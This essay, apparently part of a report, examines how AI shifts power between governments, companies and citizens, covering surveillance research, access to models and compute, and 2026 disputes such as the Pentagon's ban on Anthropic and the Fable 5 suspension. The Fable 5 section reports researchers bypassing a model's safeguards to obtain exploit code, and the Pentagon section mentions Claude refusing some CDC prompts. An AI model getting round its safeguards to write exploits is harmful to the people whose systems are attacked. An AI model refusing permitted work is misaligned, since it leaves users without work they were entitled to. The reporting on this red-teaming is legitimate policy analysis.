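A government can also learn from what people do online. Anita Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied this during the Syrian civil war, when the government controlled most of the country's internet infrastructure. She used software to sort records of killings by the regime into those aimed at particular people and those that were indiscriminate, such as the shelling of a neighbourhood. A larger share of the killings were targeted where more people could get online than where the regime restricted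 access.

Gohdes argues that shutting down the internet made it harder for the opposition to organise but also deprived the regime of information about whom to arrest or kill. This would explain why a government might want its enemies to have internet access. The study cannot fully establish causation, because the regime chose where to cut the connection and may have chosen places it already planned to bombard. People without internet access may also have found it harder to report how someone died.

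In China, the state and private firms both gained from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

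The purchases seem to have reduced protests. Police bought the software when unrest was high, and it might have died down anyway, so comparing the number of protests before and after a purchase would be misleading. The four economists instead used weather, which affects how likely people are to protest on a given day. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets had less effect in areas where police had already invested heavily in facial recognition. This evidence is indirect, and areas that bought more of the software may also have policed protests more strictly in other ways, although the result held after the economists accounted for differences such as local wealth.

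Firms that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products in the two years after a contract than before it, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and they became more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not noticeably suffer. A likely reason for the winners' growth is that the contracts gave them data to train their models. In a separate study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that police contracts led to more commercial software when they gave the firm access to more surveillance video. Product counts are a poor measure of quality, however, and the police may have picked firms that were about to grow.

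The police got a cheaper way to control crowds and the companies got money and data, while the people who lost influence had no part in the deal. AI therefore did not move power from states to companies here, or the other way round. The study does not show whether the police came to depend on their suppliers or the suppliers on the police. It does suggest that states and private capital need not be competing for power, and that citizens could lose influence without either of them losing any.

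Ordinary people in China also had access to facial recognition and could use it to unlock a phone or pay for lunch. But they did not have the camera network or the database of faces that gave the police the power to identify someone in a crowd.

### Language models so far

Language models can read more text than any police force could, which makes them useful for surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with a tool to monitor social media for calls to protest in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent its findings to Chinese authorities, which OpenAI could not confirm. The tool appeared to run partly on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI competes with Meta, but if the report is right, a model that Meta released to everyone was used in an attempt at state surveillance, and Meta could not have withdrawn it.

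A month later, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to find politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers extorting money from businesses. Older censorship software mostly searched for forbidden words, so people evaded it with puns and historical allusions, many of which a language model can recognise. Democracies have shown interest too. Axios reported in March 2025 that the American State Department planned to cancel the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, using AI to search their social media accounts.

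Governments can also censor models' answers. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere, and found that the Chinese models refused more often and answered less accurately. Guriev and colleagues' finding about censored internet access may therefore apply to AI, since someone could use an excellent model every day and learn nothing that embarrasses the government. People with access to a model's weights can undo some of this censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions, which would have been impossible if DeepSeek had only offered R1 as a service.

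The best figures on tax enforcement come from an older kind of machine learning. Marco Battaglini and colleagues used Italian tax records to train a model that predicts who is evading tax. They estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with ones the model chose would increase the evasion detected by up to 38%. That would be a large gain in state capacity without hiring more inspectors. But they based the estimate on past audits, and taxpayers might change their behaviour once they learned how the model chose people.

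Citizens also use language models when dealing with institutions. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written with a language model's help, with a slightly higher share in areas with less education. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that people whose complaints appeared to be AI-written were more likely to get compensation from their bank. This supports Zuckerberg's example of the lawyer, though people who use AI may also differ in other ways, such as persistence. The bureau is a government agency that takes complaints about companies, so these people were using AI to seek the state's help rather than to challenge it.

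In June 2024, a Kenyan developer built Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that explained how a proposed tax law would affect people. Young Kenyans had already begun to organise against the bill online, and after mass protests in which police killed dozens of people, President William Ruto withdrew it. The chatbot shows how easy it has become to explain a long, technical bill to the people it would tax. No one can tell whether it changed the outcome, because the protesters also had social media and strong reasons to be angry.

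Most of this evidence shows that people and governments use language models, and none of it measures a change in power the way Guriev and colleagues or Beraja and colleagues tried to. The examples don't yet justify concluding that governments are gaining more power than citizens, because surveillance projects get leaked and reported, while everyday uses such as writing a better letter to the tax office go unreported even when a million people benefit from them.

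### Why early and late effects differ

The first people to use a technology are rarely typical, and its content changes as others join. Guriev and colleagues cite research which found that broadband in Germany, Britain and Italy at first gave people more entertainment and made them less likely to vote. In Italy, broadband began to help the populist Five Star Movement after social media arrived, so a researcher who used data only up to 2007 would have concluded that the internet made Italians politically passive.

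Authorities also need time to respond. Two and a half years after the Russian protests, Durov left VK and the country, saying he had refused to give the security service data about people organising protests in Ukraine. Later in 2014, a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a businessman with ties to the Kremlin, took full ownership of the network. The study of VK measures protests on a single weekend in 2011, when Durov still ran it, so its estimate is weak evidence of how much the network helped protesters or the police afterwards.

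The state does not always catch up. In September 2025, more than a decade after social media became common in Nepal, the government blocked most large social networks. The block helped set off protests that brought down the prime minister within a week. Young protesters then used the chat service Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government.

Most of the studies could not have detected a successful response by the state. Suppose two regions of a country each have 10 protests a year, and one of them gets mobile internet. Access adds 2 protests there, but the government uses what it learns from the network to improve policing everywhere, which prevents 3 protests in each region. The region with internet now has 9 protests and the other has 7. A study comparing the two regions would correctly report that access led to 2 more protests, even though both regions have fewer protests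 than before.

Guriev and colleagues found that the effect of 3G on approval, measured by comparing covered and uncovered regions, stayed fairly stable from 2008 to 2017. This comparison would miss the effect of a censor or police force that acts on the whole country, which would affect both groups alike. It also becomes impossible once every region has coverage. Rubin's estimates cover a longer period, from 1530 to 1600, and shrink by almost half. He attributes this partly to the spread of presses to other cities, so the decline may reflect the changing comparison more than any weakening of printing's power.

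Broad access to AI would raise the same problem sooner. If nearly everyone gets similar models within a few months, researchers will have little chance to compare places with and without access. They could compare countries whose governments adopt AI at different speeds, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and the most capable governments would probably adopt it first.

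## Who has access to advanced AI in 2026 and who gains

More than a billion people now use AI every week, and using a model through a company's service has become common. Meanwhile, a few companies have increased their share of the world's compute, and developers have begun to reserve some of their most capable systems for selected customers.

### Using AI through a company's service

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, passed one billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion, about one in seven people in the world, by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. By December more than 100 million people were paying for it, roughly one user in twelve, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI supplied all these figures, and outsiders cannot check them.

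Paying users get a better product. In December OpenAI added "dots" to its $20-a-month plan. These are AI agents that work without waiting for a request, and each can browse websites on its own cloud computer. OpenAI did not say whether people without a subscription would get them. A year's subscription costs $240, more than a fifth of the average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income.

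People in rich countries use AI far more than people in poor ones. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its population share, while India's was about a quarter of its population share. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

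Both findings can be true, because growth rates are high where few people have started using AI. A country that goes from 1% to 4% has quadrupled its use but gained fewer users per head than one that goes from 30% to 40%. Both studies are a year old and describe the developers' own customers, so they leave out China, where neither company offers its service.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely depending on who is surveyed. According to US Census Bureau figures restated by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of all American businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries. The figure in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants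 in its training programme for small businesses.

| Survey | Who answered | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | American businesses of all sizes | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme | 86% |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business, because the bureau contacts 200,000 firms in each round and does not choose them for their interest in growth or training. The bureau asks only about AI use in the previous two weeks, and most American businesses are very small, which lowers the average. Willison (2026) charted the same data by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of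 those with 20 to 49. Census figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services and now asks about AI used in any part of the business.

Many of these firms use AI lightly. Only 15% of businesses in Goldman Sachs's survey had fully built it into their main operations. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but use averaged an hour and a half a week.

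### Holding a model's weights

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4, although the margins of error overlap.

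The lag seems somewhat longer for cyber attacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

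Later evidence gives less reason to think the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. If closed models start to improve faster, the difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same.

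A government that lost access to the best closed model could therefore fall back on a model about as good as the best one from six months earlier. That would be a strong alternative for translating letters or sorting tax returns, but it might be a poor one in a cyber conflict against an opponent with the newest model.

Most of the leading open-weight models of early 2026 in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Google and OpenAI have released smaller open-weight models. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, released the weights of several earlier models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a service. If other companies did the same, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the newest closed models every month.

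### Owning compute

Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated even as use of AI spreads. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain, because Epoch AI has to infer much of it from company accounts and press reports, and the estimate that Goodman cites is about as high without counting Meta.

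The four largest spenders have also raised their spending plans during 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their forecasts of capital spending, which covers all buildings and equipment but now goes largely to AI.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in January (billion dollars) | Plan for 2026 in October (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
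| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Few governments could match this spending, but the companies are struggling to fund it. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest owners of data centres could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. As the companies borrow more and sell more shares, they depend more on investors, who can refuse to fund them. In late October, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their results.

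Developers depend on these owners to different degrees. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, while Google's and Meta's AI laboratories can use machines their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic the equivalent of 1.2 million. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Owners also need compute for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

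Anthropic has signed contracts for about $637 billion of compute, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Google, one of its suppliers, also sells competing models. Google could hurt Anthropic badly by withholding compute, but it would lose a contract worth as much as $114.5 billion through 2033.

These ownership data are a poor guide to the power of particular governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without tracking which country the chips are in, and American companies often build data centres abroad. A government can inspect or seize machines on its own territory no matter who owns them. The data also leave out chips that smugglers have brought into China.

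### Having a say in the terms

People who use the same AI model may not have access to the same capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full capabilities. Google also limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model later that month.

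Some models are available only inside the company that made them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, according to The Next Web. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how close publicly available models are to the best that exist.

There is a good case for limiting cyber functions. AISI points out that defenders with the best closed models have some time to repair their systems before open models with similar abilities but without the same safeguards become available. But a small hospital that a developer has not approved cannot use that time as an approved large bank can. The time is also short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

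Developers choose most of the trusted customers, although governments have ordered some restrictions. Customers can complain or leave, but they have no vote on the selection criteria.

Buying shares would give them little more influence. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. According to Kahawatungu's summary of the filing, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic also does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future.

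### Who earns money from AI

Users have gained from falling prices. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

AISI compared costs more recently, using tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices.

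The leading developers have kept growing despite cheaper substitutes. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by investors valuing the company more highly. Its operating loss was $693 million. These are the company's own figures, but it could face legal penalties for misstating them in the filing.

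OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. Mediasat puts it at $10 billion a quarter, citing the company's chief financial officer. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year, about $17.5 billion a quarter. Axios's figure projects recent sales over a full year, which could explain part of the gap, but both figures are too uncertain to support conclusions.

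Much of the developers' income goes to the suppliers of compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to late July, about eight times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. This resembles the earlier example with many developers and scarce compute, in which most of the profit went to the owners of compute and the chip makers. But Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, so competition had not pushed its prices down to its costs.

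Firms that buy AI have reported less benefit from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were using AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives also reported that AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. This suggests that most firms had not yet saved much, rather than that they had passed their savings on to customers in a competitive market. Both surveys rely on what managers say about their own companies.

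Market shares and revenue do not measure political power. Walmart takes in more money every month than Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, but a government that wants to find weaknesses in its own computer networks may need Anthropic more. Growth can also make a company easier to pressure. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, so it has more to lose from a dispute with a large customer than it did as a small laboratory.

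### Jobs, wages and taxes

Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI may be the first workers to lose bargaining power. In an August 2026 update of their research on American workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs.

Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software, so young programmers would have struggled even without AI. In their original 2025 study, the three economists compared younger and older workers within the same firms and left out technology companies, and the decline remained. A slump in one industry is therefore unlikely to explain the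 whole decline, but firms that cut costs may stop hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result with Danish records. They followed workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on pay or hours in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their data cover workers of all ages and end before companies began to use AI agents widely.

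Executives' reports are consistent with a decline in employment among beginners. A firm with 100 employees that usually hires five graduates a year and now hires four has cut graduate hiring by a fifth but its workforce by only 1%. Its chief executive could easily report that AI had no effect on employment. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

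In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received 53.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. A falling labour share can be a sign that production depends less on workers, but AI is unlikely to explain much of this fall. The share was above 60% at the start of the century, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed. If only a minority of firms have seen any effect on productivity, AI can't yet have changed the division of national income much.

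Government revenue has not yet shifted from workers to AI companies either. In the year to September 2025, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue and corporate income tax about 9%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some individual income tax falls on dividends and other gains from capital, so the share from work is below 84%, but it is still far larger than the corporate share.

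Corporate tax receipts fell by about 15% that year, despite the boom in AI investment. A law from July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, so a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips can greatly reduce its taxable profit. Like the tax on owners' spending in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, this avoids discouraging investment. But while AI companies keep expanding quickly, they may pay little corporate tax, and the federal government will continue to depend on taxes from people who work.

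## Disputes between governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes between governments and AI companies give more direct evidence of which side would yield in a conflict than figures on revenue and compute, which only measure what each side owns. In these disputes, both sides made threats and sometimes had to carry them out.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable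 enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon might designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

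Both sides could manage without a deal. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic stood to lose at most about $100 million a year, roughly 2% of its 2025 revenue. The more serious threat was to its other business. On February 27, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

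In the earlier data centre example, a government that lowers the company's fallback by 20 million dollars raises its own share by 10 million without improving its own fallback. But a threat to do this works best if the company gives in before the government has to carry it out. After Hegseth acted, the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its own systems within 180 days, and its contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

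The government and Anthropic never fully broke off relations. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

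Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
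| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information technology product or otherwise manipulate it |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive does not matter, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

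The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot let a supplier decide what it may do in the middle of a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

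She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. A soldier can refuse an order on the spot, whereas Anthropic could only decline to supply the next model or sue for breach of contract. However, a model may itself refuse if its developer trained restrictions into it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If software replaces soldiers, the power to refuse may therefore depend on how the developer trained the model before delivery.

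Neither side has given way on the two restrictions. The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work but does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

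Anthropic estimates that the Pentagon's ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently did not expect the ban to ruin the company.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the American government used its export control powers to ban foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could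 not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not order shut down. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem.

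Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). After the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. On June 26, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

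Some of these promises continued work Anthropic was already doing, and the company says it wants binding rules for the whole industry, so it may not have given up much. Still, it conceded more here than it did to the Pentagon. A likely reason is that the Pentagon's contract was a small part of its business, while this order took its best public model away from every customer. Bove also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might have worried about a company whose models the government could turn off at will. The government's request was also easier to accept, because Anthropic could agree to more testing without abandoning restrictions it considered part of its purpose.

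Export controls also took effect faster than a lawsuit could overturn them. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited a month for a provisional ruling and six months for Judge Lin's final one. If Fable 5 had stayed offline for six months, it might have been out of date by the time the company won.

### A voluntary accord

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on September 9, 2026, and three days later Amodei published an essay urging the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Trump opposed guardrails and, according to Axios, said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

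On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls and a board committee and to hire an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, though he called it "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the world's AI compute, were not among the six companies. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military work.

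The companies got a public sign of approval without binding duties, and Trump could show that he was acting without slowing the industry down. Either side could also withdraw with little consequence. An earlier set of commitments suggests that companies may keep such promises only in part. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their commitments to the Biden administration, using what each had disclosed. The average score was about half of the maximum. Some companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, so actual compliance could be higher.

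The government could still pressure the signatories in other ways. On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced an audit and never held one might face legal action even though the accord is voluntary. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton's influence will depend partly on whether Congress gives him powers that the accord did not.

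### Europe's power to fine

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the European Union's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, 3% would be about $6 billion.

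The companies' main threat is to keep products out of Europe. Meta has already done this with Llama 4, a family of open-weight models it released in April 2025. Its terms do not allow people and firms based in the EU to use the models, although they may use products that companies elsewhere build on them. Someone in Paris might still find a copy to download, but a company there could not build a product on it without breaking those terms. Meta also refused to sign the Commission's code of practice that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal had little effect on the other companies, and the Commission could still enforce the law against Meta.

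The European Commission has given way to business pressure over the timing of the AI Act. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked it to postpone much of the Act for two years. It refused at first but proposed a delay that November. The resulting law took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Much of the pressure came from ordinary European firms that buy AI, and European governments need their investment. This fits the theory that business has structural power better than the idea that American developers overpowered the EU.

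In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries that regulate or tax American technology companies with tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. After the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025, the United States responded within weeks by barring Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country. An American AI developer in a dispute with Brussels can therefore hope that its government will retaliate on its behalf.

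The European Commission's powers over AI models were only four months old in December 2026. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening an investigation, so a few months without action would be weak evidence that it is afraid to act. It may also influence developers without using its powers, since those that want to sell in Europe have a reason to prepare the required documents before anyone asks for them.

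### Data centres waiting for electricity in Texas

A place that hosts a data centre should have some leverage over the owner if the centre is hard to move. Texas partly tested this in August 2026 when it paused grid approvals for data centres. Companies wanted to connect quickly, while the state wanted to avoid blackouts and keep other customers from paying for new power lines. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, over twice the highest demand it had ever met.

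Many of these requests were speculative, because a company that wants one data centre may apply in several places and build at whichever site gets power first. But even if three quarters of the projects were never built, the state would still have a long queue, so it could lose one company and connect the next. This improves its bargaining position even if every company can go elsewhere.

A pause puts the most pressure on owners who have finished building but are not yet connected to the grid. Suppose a company has $10 billion worth of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If the chips sit in a finished building without power, each six months of waiting costs about $1 billion. If they are still in boxes, the company can send them to a site in Ohio. It can also build its own gas power station, although turbines are scarce and it may need permits for those too.

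Texas had already used some of this leverage. A 2025 law requires large new customers to pay more of the costs of connecting and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Companies kept applying after it passed, which suggests these terms were not severe enough to drive them away. The pause will be stronger evidence that immobile assets give a state leverage if owners of half-built sites accept higher charges or stricter conditions. If they mostly move their next projects to other states, Texas will have gained some time for its grid but little bargaining power.

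### Chips for China

The American government has more leverage over chips, because Nvidia designs most of the best ones and must follow American law wherever it sells them. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on sales to China. Nvidia had to write off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person and argued that a ban would only help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei.

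In July the government agreed to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Nvidia could return to a market it had lost, and the government could collect money from sales that would otherwise not have happened.

Huang's success shows that a company with good access to the president can change national security policy. But the deal did not bring the sales he wanted, because China's government discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips so that they would buy Chinese ones. China gave up better chips in the short run to become less dependent on American permission later. In August 2026, Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter still assumed no data centre sales to China, according to HotHardware.

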